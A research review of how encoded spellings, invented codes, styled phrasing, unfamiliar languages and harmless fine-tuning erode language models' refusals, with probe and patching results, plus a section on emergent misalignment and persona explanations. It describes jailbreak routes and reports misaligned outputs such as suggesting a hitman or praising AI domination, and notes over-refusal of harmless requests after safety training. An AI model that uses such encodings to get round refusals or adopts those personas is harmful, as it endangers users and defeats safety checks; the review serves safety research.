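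Insertions are an exception. At the 40% level, the model failed every maths problem but still gave unsafe answers to 36.0% of the requests. The automatic judges might have been mistaking gibberish for harmful advice, so the researchers read the answers from the 30% level themselves. Of these, 37% were coherent responses to the harmful request and another 7% were partly related, compared with the judges' rate of 45%. Of the answers to matching harmless requests, 28% were coherent and 12% were partly related.

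Inserting characters into a request leaves the original ones in order, so a model can understand the general meaning even when it misses exact details. That is often enough for giving advice or writing an article, but a maths problem needs every detail. A zero on an exam therefore does not prove that a model understood nothing, and researchers who use exam scores to rule out comprehension failure should also include some harmless open-ended requests.

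### What happens inside the model

The fine-tuned Llama model has 32 layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property of the text from these numbers. Li and colleagues trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in plain English, then applied the same probes to encoded requests. They measured how often a probe gave a higher harmfulness score to a random harmful request than to a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%.

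In layers 16 to 20, the probes scored about 99% on plain requests and about 80% on encoded ones. In the first eight layers, they did no better than chance on encoded requests. So the model represents the harm in an encoded request, partly in the same way as in plain English, but the signal appears in later layers and is less distinct. One of the three possible answers is that values attach to a shared representation of meaning. If that is right, an encoded request only partly activates that representation.

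To test whether the weaker signal affects behaviour, the researchers used activation patching. While the model processed an encoded harmful request, they replaced some of its activations with those it produced for the same request in plain English. Unsafe answers fell from 52% to 2% in the model with harmless-only training, and from 68% to 8% in the model trained with 10% harmful examples. The ability to refuse had evidently survived fine-tuning, but encoded requests didn't trigger it. The published results don't include a control using activations from a harmless plain-English request, so some of the fall might come from disturbing the model rather than from restoring a signal of harm.

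The researchers also tested which layers handle the code by switching off, in groups, the small adjustments that fine-tuning had added to every layer. Without the adjustments in the first eight layers, the model decoded only 2.3% of encoded questions, down from 85.3%, while its plain-English scores held up. Without those in the last eight, it still decoded 74.3%, but its score on encoded tasks dropped from 57.0% to 36.0%. Decoding seems to depend most on the early layers, with later ones helping the model use what it has decoded.

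### Did the values change, or did they never apply?

Learning the code might have weakened Llama's refusals. Alternatively, the refusals might never have applied to requests written in the code, and this only became visible once Llama could read them.

The evidence counts against general weakening as the explanation, although ordinary fine-tuning can erode refusal even when the data is harmless. General weakening should also appear in plain English, but the plain-English failure rate was only 1.7% after harmless-only training. In the prompt experiments, Gemini and Claude gave unsafe answers in code after seeing only harmless examples, without any change to their weights.

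In the most informative test, Li and colleagues added examples of refusals to Llama's training. Examples in plain English lowered the failure rate in code only from 40.3% to 38.3%, while the same examples in code lowered it to 8.3%, with no loss of ability. If the model had only lacked practice at refusing, the plain-English examples should have helped more.

This is also one of the few experiments in which researchers taught a model a value in distorted text. The model learned the value and applied it in that text. The experiment cannot show whether the lesson would have carried over to plain English, because Llama already refused nearly everything there and had almost no room to improve (its failure rate fell from 1.7% to 1.0%). It also does not show whether safety training in one artificial spelling carries over to others, because Li and colleagues taught and tested the refusals in a single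 code.

The harmless-only training set could also explain the 40.3%. Every encoded request in it received a helpful answer, so the model may have learned to always comply in code. That habit would not affect its behaviour in plain English, and refusals in plain English would not change it. The examples in Gemini's and Claude's prompts could have had the same effect. On this reading, training did change the model's values, but only for encoded text.

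Tests using spellings that a model can already read are useful here because they involve no training examples. Besides look-alike letters, Zhang and colleagues tested a bold mathematical alphabet from Unicode, the standard for computer characters. Three of their four models could decode it perfectly.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, plain | Harmful requests refused, bold alphabet | Harmless requests refused, plain | Harmless requests refused, bold alphabet |
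|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 59% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 86% | 11% | 9% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 44% | 16% | 6% |

Tülu refused fewer than half of the harmful requests in a spelling it could read without difficulty, even though it had received no examples that might have taught it to comply. This is consistent with its refusal training never having fully applied to that spelling. The effect was small in Qwen. Llama refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, so it had become worse at telling them apart, and it refused almost everything written in look-alike letters. These refusal rates are not directly comparable with the rates of unsafe answers in the code experiments, because an answer that is not a refusal may still be useless or harmless.

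In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each unfamiliar jailbreak and selected the best. Safety improved significantly as they took more samples, so the models could apparently produce a safe answer but did not do so consistently. The researchers blame refusal training for encouraging superficial shortcuts, such as reacting to features of the training prompts, which fail on prompts that look different.

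The evidence favours the view that the refusals never fully extended to the code, although a habit of complying may have made the problem worse. The evidence is mixed for GPT-4.1 mini, whose failure rate in plain English rose from zero before fine-tuning to 13.3% afterwards, presumably because of the harmful examples.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

With 100 requests per test, a rate near 40% is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. The difference between 1.7% and 40.3% is much larger than that, but small changes are less certain. For example, plain-English failures rose from 1.7% to 5.3% as harmful examples increased, a difference of only three or four requests. Li and colleagues repeated three of the comparisons with 300 requests and got similar results, but the extra 200 were only rewordings of the original 100. Their automatic labels seem reliable, since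 a human annotator agreed with 96 of the first 100 for GPT-4.1 mini.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On HarmBench, a broader set of harmful requests, Llama's failure rate after harmless-only training was 4.7% in plain English and 46.0% in code. In three-turn conversations, the same model failed 12.67% of the time in plain English and 15.33% in code.

Mistral-7B had no gap either, giving unsafe answers to 80.3% of plain requests and 78.0% of encoded ones. Because it already answered most plain requests unsafely, this result is not evidence that its values carried over to encoded text. The larger models tested still had a gap. Llama3-70B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 2% on plain requests to 63% on encoded ones, and Gemma-4-31B's rose from 11% to 67%, while their task scores changed by at most four points.

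The codes are artificial, and this is the biggest limit on what the results show about spelling. Nobody writes ordinary web text in them, or in the other codes tested. Two of those, of the same general kind, gave Llama failure rates of 73.3% and 66.7%, and a rule that rearranges text instead of replacing letters raised Gemini's from 1.0% to 23.3%. Typos and leetspeak leave much of a word intact, and both appear in pretraining data, so safety training in plain English may carry over to them more easily.

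Some older figures suggest that values taught in plain text also apply in leetspeak. In 2023, Wei and colleagues put 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 in both plain English and leetspeak. GPT-4 complied with about three in leetspeak and one in plain English, and Claude v1.3 complied with none in either. Maddula's results for Gemma 2 9B also show no sign that leetspeak weakens a model's values. The model understood nearly all the leetspeak prompts and gave fewer harmful answers to them than to plain English ones. Neither study is large, and Maddula's prompts also contained emojis.

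Lessons from plain text can also carry over in part. Zhang and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of its training after pretraining. At each stage, they subtracted the share of harmless requests the model refused from the share of harmful ones it refused, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. Between the first stage and the last, this score rose from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in look-alike letters. Most of the improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, which Tülu's developers had trained for. The improvement carried over to look-alike letters almost in full, but it did not close the gap between the two spellings, which was 35 points at the first stage and 34 at the last.

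This result seems to differ from that of Li and colleagues, who found that training on plain-English refusals had almost no effect on responses in an invented code. The reason may be that look-alike letters are much closer to ordinary text than the code is. It may also be that Li and colleagues taught when to refuse, while this study taught when to help. An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching the same lesson each time and moving away from ordinary spelling in small steps.

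### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so it can decode a strange request and consider the plain version. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train models to do this. The developers taught the model the text of their safety rules, first through examples of reasoning that refer to the rules and then through reinforcement learning, in which a reward model with access to the rules scored the answers. In one published example, OpenAI's o1 model decodes an encoded request, notices that the user is trying to get around the rules, checks the relevant policy and refuses.

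OpenAI reports that the training generalised well to safety problems unlike those in the training data, and that o1 did better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. OpenAI gives no separate results for encoded text, but the example is consistent with Llama's drop from about 40% to 14.3% when it wrote out the request first, which needed no training on safety rules.

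Another approach is to rewrite the request before the model answers it. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict standard that a safe response to one version of a request should guarantee a safe response to every version with the same meaning. Models fell short of this standard when the researchers changed only the structure of a request, for example by splitting it over several turns. The researchers' remedy is to have a model rewrite each input as a plain English instruction, then check how the model responds to that instruction. This significantly increased refusals of harmful requests without making the model refuse harmless ones. However, it depends on accurate rewriting, and Zhu and colleagues found that a model asked to clean up misspelled text can damage it badly.

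In a broader comparison of 32 models, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) also found that the three safest were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. These models differ from the others in more than reasoning, so the ranking does not show how much reasoning contributed to their safety.

The ability to reason does not ensure that a model applies its values to encoded text. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet gave unsafe encoded answers while using their normal reasoning settings. A model may reason about how to carry out an encoded request but not about whether it should.

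More recent systems in the same study behaved differently. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with only 1% of the encoded harmful requests. It refused 26% of them with a reply in code and 70% with a reply in plain English. Li and colleagues report no exam scores in code for this model, so its refusals might mean that its values now apply to encoded text, or that it refuses anything written in code, as Llama did with look-alike letters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty answers, which Li and colleagues attribute to new filtering by the provider, and they left both models out of the results. They ran these tests in April 2026, so later models may differ.

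## What harmless fine-tuning in one style or script does to refusal

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer it saw in training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a thousand harmless requests that all begin "Write a poem to", each followed by a poem. None of the answers is a refusal, so the model can fit every example by learning to answer any request for a poem with a poem, whatever the topic. The examples include no harmful topics, so nothing in them teaches the model to make an exception. If a user then made a harmful request for a poem, the new habit would conflict with the model's earlier training to refuse.

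Llama may have formed the same habit when it learned the code from harmless examples. But any training set containing only answered requests might weaken refusal in every form. If the habit is specific to the form, compliance with harmful requests should rise much more in that form than in others, and training on a few refusals written in that form should reverse the increase.

### Harmful requests with and without a style phrase

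In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) first tested models that other developers had trained. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven test sets and had GPT-4o cut each one to its core, using only words from the original. This removed phrases such as "create a list". They then gave both versions to 36 models, and 32 complied more often with the full request. The effect was largest in the Mistral family and small or reversed in the Llama and Gemma families, and it did not depend on a model's size or release date.

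Removing the style phrase can also remove the request. Mistral-Nemo refused the phrase "chemical warfare agents" but complied when asked to create a list of them, and the bare phrase does not ask for anything in particular. A smaller test partly addresses this problem. The researchers added six style phrases to 50 core phrases, and average compliance across the 36 models rose by 1.5 percentage points for lists, 3.5 for computer code, 5.1 for legal documents, 10.2 for poems, 13.4 for news stories and 28.7 for Shakespearean English. "Create a list to" turns a phrase into a request as fully as the others do, so the larger increases must have another cause. Shakespearean English may, for instance, suggest a different kind of speaker. The effect also varied by model, and the legal phrase raised compliance in only 16 of the 36.

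The developers of the OLMo models have published their instruction data, so Xiao and colleagues could search it for the style phrases. Phrases that had made a model comply overlapped more with the training data than phrases that had not. The proposed mechanism predicts this, but it is only a correlation, and phrases that are common in training data may differ from rare ones in other ways.

### Fine-tuning on lists and poems

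To test the mechanism directly, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of several versions of a set of 1,000 harmless Alpaca requests. One version kept the original varied wording, and one removed the style phrases. In others, every request was for a list or every request was for a poem. GPT-4o wrote new answers for each version. The researchers then tested each fine-tuned model on the 2,134 harmful requests in all of these styles, and repeated the experiment three times.

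Compliance rose in every combination of training and test style, so some of the damage was general, but it rose most sharply when the two styles matched. Training on lists did the most damage overall and also affected the other styles, while training on the original varied wording did the least. Moving the style phrase from the beginning of the request to the end made little difference. Replacing some styled examples with unstyled ones greatly reduced the effect.

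A model trained on "Create a list to" complied more with harmful requests for lists, even when they were worded quite differently. The effect was much smaller with requests that shared the wording but did not ask for a list. The increase in compliance therefore seems to depend mainly on the kind of answer requested, which is part of a request's meaning. A misspelled request still asks for the same kind of answer, so the experiment is weaker evidence about spelling than the paper's title might suggest.

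### Refusals in the same style

Xiao and colleagues' repair, SafeStyle, adds 50 harmful requests with refusals to the training data, written in the same style as the rest. They tested it in larger runs, with 10,000 harmless examples in each of six styles. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often Llama complied with harmful requests written in the style of the training data.

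| Style | No safety examples | Safety examples in ordinary wording | Safety examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Computer code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

The researchers ran the same test on Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-12B. Without safety examples, compliance rose in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and style. With SafeStyle, compliance fell below its starting level in all 18, and the models still learned to write in the new styles about as well as they did without it.

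Safety examples in ordinary wording also limited the increase in compliance, almost as well as style-matched ones for lists and by more than half for poems. Refusals in plain English had hardly improved Llama's behaviour on encoded requests, perhaps because an encoded request differs much more from an ordinary one than a request for a poem does. Matching the style also mattered less on Dolly, a real training set with varied wording. Fine-tuning on Dolly alone raised Llama's compliance by 41.6 points. With ordinary safety examples added, compliance fell by 3.7 points, and with SafeStyle it fell by 4.5.

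Adding refusals to the training data can also make a model too cautious. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on data that included five copies of each of 47 refusals. The share of harmless but harmful-sounding English requests that it refused rose from 9.6% to between 13% and 15%. Xiao and colleagues tested their repaired models on ordinary requests. That test would catch a model that refused every list, but it might miss one that refused harmless requests because they sounded harmful.

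### Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal too

Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless text can weaken refusal, so a rise in compliance after training on poems does not show that the poems caused it. The broadest evidence on ordinary training comes from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned seven chat models on five harmless English datasets using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They used 1,600 examples per run and repeated each run with three random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the examples. They counted refusal as weakened if compliance with 288 harmful requests rose by at least ten points.

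Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, raising compliance by a median of 22 points. Dolly weakened refusal in 18 runs and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming requests, in 15. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact, although the maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, compliance had already risen by a median of 9 points after 200 examples.

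Results varied a great deal between runs that differed only in the seed. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 59.0%, 34.4% and 47.2% after three runs on Alpaca. Across all the models and datasets, results from the three seeds typically differed by 5 percentage points, and at most by 26. Anyone who compares one run in an unusual style with one run in a normal style could easily mistake this variation for an effect of form.

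Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, as Xiao and colleagues did. Training on Alpaca this way raised compliance to between 73.6% and 83.0%. The recipes differ too much for a direct comparison, but plain instructions can clearly produce rises as large as the 28 or even 57 points seen with a matched style. The evidence for an effect of style therefore comes from comparing matched and unmatched styles.

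The datasets may differ in how much damage they do because the general damage works in much the same way as the damage from poems. Harmful test requests are mostly short instructions to write or explain something, and so are the requests in Alpaca. A model that learns to answer every short instruction would comply with more harmful ones, while a model trained on maths problems would change less. OLMo's result does not fit this explanation well, and Cao and colleagues leave open why some data does more damage than others.

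To examine what changes inside the model, the researchers trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied the same probes to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models tested, including some that complied with most harmful requests. At the last token before the reply, however, the models with weakened refusal retained a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, and those the model went on to answer had moved furthest.

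So the models could still distinguish harmful requests, but that information had less influence on how they began their answers. A probe shows only whether information is present, not whether the model uses it, and on requests from other sources the separation at the end of the request shrank somewhat. *DataShield* (2026) also found that harmful and harmless prompts stayed clearly separable after harmless fine-tuning, even as compliance rose. Another repair that Xiao and colleagues tested, which limits how much fine-tuning can change the first tokens of an answer, is consistent with this explanation. Without any safety examples, it kept the rise in Llama's compliance below one point in all six styles.

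Encoded requests seem to cause a different problem, because the signal of harm in them was weaker. Applying the probes to poems and lists would help show whether a change of style weakens the model's recognition of harm or only the step from recognition to refusal.

### Fine-tuning on an unfamiliar language

In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on harmless Alpaca instructions in three languages it did not know, Newari (spoken in Nepal) and two artificial ones. They then gave each version of the model 100 harmful requests, both in English and in its new language.

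| Training language | Unsafe answers in English | Unsafe answers in the new language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newari | 32 | 44 | 12 |
| Altered Newari | 28 | 65 | 37 |
| Encoded English | 32 | 59 | 27 |
| Newari, with translation examples | 44 | 49 | 5 |
| Altered Newari, with translation examples | 42 | 67 | 25 |

The researchers conclude that learning a new language breaks a model's safety training. However, they give no results for the model before fine-tuning, and their training data was a translation of Alpaca, which weakened refusal in every one of Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs. Untranslated Alpaca might have produced roughly the same 28 to 44 unsafe answers in English. Only the gap between the two columns points to an effect of the new language, and with 100 requests the two Newari gaps could be due to chance.

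The larger gaps are harder to dismiss, but another test in the same study makes them look less stable. The researchers asked 51 different harmful questions in the new languages and judged only the first 100 tokens of each answer. Newari had the widest gap in the main test, but here the ranking reversed, with 14 unsafe answers from the model trained on altered Newari and 36 from the one trained on ordinary Newari.

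Adding translation examples between English and each new language raised the number of unsafe answers in English from 32 to 44 in one case and from 28 to 42 in the other, but had little effect in the new languages. Perhaps linking the two languages allowed the habit of complying to spread.

Upadhayay and Behzadan also tested two commercial models. After fine-tuning on 4,000 harmless examples, an OpenAI model (GPT-4o mini in the text, GPT-4o in the table) gave 7 unsafe answers in English and 31 in the new language. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned a new language from examples in the prompt and gave 57 unsafe answers in it. For English, the table lists 100 unsafe answers and no safe ones, whereas the text reports no successful attacks. The text is almost certainly right, and the table's two counts are probably swapped. Claude's weights never changed, so fine-tuning damage cannot explain its 57 unsafe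 answers. Its refusals may not have extended to the new language.

A gap in refusal between languages can appear even when the training data contains none of the weaker language. Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic classifier then flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%, with no detectable change in English. When they replaced the Korean examples with more English and Chinese ones, the Korean rate still rose to about 18%. General damage to refusal may therefore show up first in a language where refusal was already fragile, and the gaps in *Tongue-Tied* could have arisen in the same way.

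The classifier's estimate of the rise was too high. Three native Korean speakers, who did not know which answers came from the fine-tuned model, each found an increase, but only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's. The classifier also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmless prompts. But random weight changes as large as those from fine-tuning caused no detectable rise, so the content of the training must have mattered.

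### How much of the loss is specific to form

The share of the loss in refusal that is due to form ranges from nearly all to none. Measuring this share requires compliance rates from before and after fine-tuning, both in the trained form and in ordinary English. *When Style Breaks Safety* gives these rates for two styles. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) give them for languages in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They translated the same 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages, fine-tuned six small models on each version, and tested them on 440 harmful requests in English and in the training language. The table shows the change in compliance in percentage points.

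| Model | Training form | Change in that form | Change in ordinary English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News stories | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Legal documents | +56.7 | +52.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | +42.6 | +41.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | +25.4 | +46.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | +12.6 | +15.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | −9.3 | +16.0 |

Almost all of the loss of refusal was specific to the training style after training on news stories, but less than a tenth of it was after training on legal documents. In three of the four language rows, compliance rose more in English than in the language of the training data, the opposite of what the mechanism predicts.

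Hawkins and colleagues chose Portuguese and Hindi for this comparison after seeing that they produced the largest changes in Gemma-3-1B, so these rows are not a fair sample of languages. Their results for Gemma-3-4B also support the mechanism. Training it in Portuguese quadrupled its compliance in Portuguese, while most of the non-English training reduced its compliance in English. They also report that in two-thirds of cases compliance grew proportionally more in the training language than it did when both training and testing were in English. However, the models usually started from a lower rate in other languages, so the same rise in percentage points would be a larger proportional increase. For example, Gemma-3-1B's compliance after Portuguese training rose 3.4-fold in Portuguese and 2.4-fold in English, although the two increases were nearly the same in percentage points.

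None of these experiments changed only the spelling. In the experiment with four copies of a model, the leetspeak copy might refuse less often just because it was fine-tuned. To rule that out, a researcher would also need to train copies on harmless text unrelated to honesty, in both plain English and leetspeak, and repeat each run with several seeds.

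## When unusual wording suggests a different kind of speaker

Fine-tuning on harmless requests can weaken a model's refusals simply by giving it the habit of answering. Wording may also affect a model's values by suggesting what kind of person wrote the text, as an email full of swearing gives an impression of its sender.

This idea comes mostly from research on emergent misalignment, where the training examples are unusual in what they do as well as in how they sound.

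### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow task

In the best-known experiment, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). Every answer in the training data was code with an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks, as expected. But it also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning.

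The control experiments suggest why this happened. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly requested it, for example to teach a class, so flawed code alone was not enough. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent behind the answers matters, because a programmer who secretly gives people unsafe code is a different kind of person from one who supplies it for a class. However, the controls changed what the user asked for, so they show the effect of changing the text's meaning, not its spelling.

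Another of their data sets contains almost no meaning. They told a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed the instruction before training GPT-4o on the results. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o became misaligned, most strongly when the test questions had the same structure as the training data. Sequences from a model without the evil instruction had almost no effect. So training text may not need to express a harmful idea to cause misalignment, although the two sets of sequences could also have differed in less obvious ways.

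### Choosing between speakers

During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of writer, from textbook authors to internet trolls. Later training makes it answer as a helpful assistant, but it can still imitate the others. According to the persona account, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to imitate the kind of speaker who would have written the new examples. Insecure code presented without a warning suggests a malicious or careless speaker, so training on it also makes the model more likely to show that speaker's other habits.

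Researchers have found some evidence for this inside models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activations that made a model more misaligned when strengthened and less misaligned when weakened. Vetter and colleagues looked for such features in four open models after training them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Features linked to jailbreaks, manipulation, role-play and sarcasm had become stronger, and those linked to refusal and to being an assistant had become weaker. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on the harmful advice.

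Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to values, and only a fifth of those the researchers considered promising could cause misalignment. But features picked at random from those that changed had almost no effect, so arbitrary disturbance of the model doesn't explain the misalignment. The sarcasm features respond to a mocking tone, which suggests that a change of style could affect some of the same features as harmful advice.

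The personas also seem to exist before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated kinds of bad training data act on a shared set of directions in the original model's activations. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

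There are other explanations besides the persona account. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues argue that the bad behaviour spreads by ordinary generalisation. The closer a question is to the training prompts in the original model's activations, the more misaligned the answers tend to be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning may not only make some characters more likely but also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart. Both explanations could be partly right alongside the persona account. Leetspeak training should mainly affect leetspeak prompts if similarity is what matters, but it could also affect plain English prompts if the persona account is right.

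### An illustrative calculation

One commenter on *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a forum post about training on crude but harmless answers, compares fine-tuning to a Bayesian update, which revises a probability in light of new evidence. An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for spelling.

Suppose a model's answers can come from either a careful assistant or a casual forum poster, and the assistant is 1,000 times more likely to begin with. The assistant writes "nvr" for "never" in 3% of answers, and the poster does so in 30%. Bayes' rule then gives:

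new odds of the poster = old odds × (30% ÷ 3%) = old odds × 10

Each training answer containing "nvr" makes the poster ten times more likely relative to the assistant. Suppose also that the assistant gives reckless advice 1% of the time and the poster 5%.

| Training answers containing "nvr" | Odds, assistant to poster | Probability of the poster | Expected rate of reckless advice |
|---|---|---|---|
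| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 100 to 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 1 to 10 | 90.9% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 1 to 100 | 99.0% | 5.0% |

None of these training answers contains reckless advice, but after four of them the expected rate of such advice has more than quadrupled. It can't go above 5%, which is how often the poster gives reckless advice, because spelling can only make a model as bad as the people it associates with that spelling.

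An unusual spelling also can't distinguish between groups of writers who use it equally often. Suppose malicious writers use "nvr" as often as casual posters do but are a hundred times rarer. Each "nvr" makes both groups ten times more likely relative to the assistant, so the malicious writers remain a hundred times less likely than the casual ones. A harmless spelling habit should therefore produce a lot of casualness and very little malice.

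The content of the answers is also evidence. If the assistant gets its facts right in 98% of answers and the poster in 80%, an answer that contains "nvr" but is correct multiplies the odds that the poster wrote it by about 8 instead of 10. An explanation for the spelling would have a much larger effect. If the user had asked for text-message spelling, the careful assistant would write "nvr" too, and the word would be almost no evidence of who wrote the answer. Similarly, in one experiment, training on insecure code did little harm when the user had asked for insecure code.

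Fine-tuning does not literally carry out this calculation. Nothing in the training procedure stops a model from learning to write "nvr" more often without changing anything else. The evidence for gradual inference is better when the examples are in the prompt. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler as questions and answers. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The change followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first and then sudden, much like the probabilities in the table. But the content of those facts identifies one person, which makes them a far stronger clue than a spelling habit.

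### Swearing with the facts kept

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* comes closer to testing style alone. It collected a model's answers to requests for information on randomly chosen Wikipedia topics. Another model rewrote the answers with frequent swearing while keeping the facts. Two models then checked every rewrite for other problems, such as invented details or hostility towards the reader, and only the rewrites that passed both checks were kept, about 2,000 in total.

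The author fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rewritten answers and another on the original ones, then asked both copies the questions from the first insecure-code study. The copy trained on swearing became much cruder and somewhat less coherent. For example, it told off a bored user for being vague before offering to help. Some of its answers were selfish or politically extreme, but most were not malicious.

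The automatic judge made the model look much worse, but it was biased against swearing, so the author read the 75 worst-scoring answers. Ten of them (13%) were clearly malicious, and two were selfish but not malicious. That percentage doesn't apply to all the model's answers, because the author read only the worst-scoring ones. The copy trained on the original answers produced no malicious ones.

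This is roughly what the calculation would predict for a speaker who swears a lot. The author draws the same conclusion, noting that even the harmful answers resembled an unpleasant person's behaviour more than the cartoonish evil in other emergent misalignment studies. In one answer, the model demanded help in tracking down a woman who had left town. The insecure-code model praised AI domination, which suggests a very different character.

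But the evidence is thin. The author tested one small model and did most of the manual scoring alone, though relatives checked ten of the decisions. Anyone reading the answers could also tell from the swearing which model had written them. The control differed slightly because it included original answers whose rewritten versions had failed the checks, but the author doubts this made much difference.

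The swear words themselves could also have caused the bad answers. A swear word makes a rude or aggressive continuation more likely, even in a model with no special training, so fine-tuning might have taught Llama only to start swearing. The author suggests checking this by giving the original model the beginning of a crude answer, up to the first swear word, and letting it continue. If its continuations were as malicious as the fine-tuned model's answers, there would be no need to assume that training had changed the persona more deeply.

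The same problem would arise with leetspeak if the trained model answered in leetspeak. If it answered in ordinary spelling and still behaved differently, the spelling of its answers could not be the cause of the difference.

### Crude answers and strange ones

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* trained GPT-4.1-nano on 200 harmless answers with a scatological theme, written by Claude. One answer recommends manure for improving crop yields. The trained model then answered each of eight standard questions 200 times. Harmful answers were rare but more common than from the original model, and not all of them were about excrement. They included a request for instructions to hack a government database and encouragement to a user to mix household cleaning products.

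After readers asked for a control, the author trained another copy on normal answers to the same questions, and it produced fewer harmful answers. However, the crude answers were less probable under the original model. Their initial loss averaged about 6 nats per token, compared with about 3 for the normal answers, which means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.25% for the crude answers and 5% for the normal ones. Both sets ended near 1 nat, so the crude answers required a larger change to the model. Some of the extra harmful answers might have come from this larger change and not from what the crude answers implied about the speaker.

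Some readers thought unusualness itself might cause emergent misalignment, perhaps because a model links normal behaviour with good behaviour, so that training on anything abnormal weakens both. One reader pointed out that training on unpopular aesthetic preferences causes emergent misalignment, while training on popular ones or on secure code does not. Another suggested that training on strange answers moves the model away from imitating a normal chatbot and towards the next most likely character, the "evil version of ChatGPT" seen in jailbreaks posted online. Leetspeak or typos could trigger either mechanism, because chatbots rarely write that way.

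Unusual text doesn't always make a model worse, and its effect depends on what the text is like. In a follow-up, a reader kept the scatological theme but rewrote the answers in the language of non-dualism, a spiritual tradition that denies any ultimate separation between things. One answer reads, "The farmer spreading manure is consciousness fertilizing itself as earth." These answers were even less predictable to the model, with an initial loss of about 7 nats, but training on them led to less misalignment. When asked about ruling the world, the model tended to reply that power is an illusion.

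This fits the persona account, since a mystic is probably less likely than a vulgar joker to recommend hacking. But it doesn't isolate the effect of phrasing, because the new answers also no longer help the user, and a model that replies to everything with spiritual remarks has little opportunity to give harmful advice. When the reader improved the style of the crude answers without adding the spiritual language, harmful outputs still appeared.

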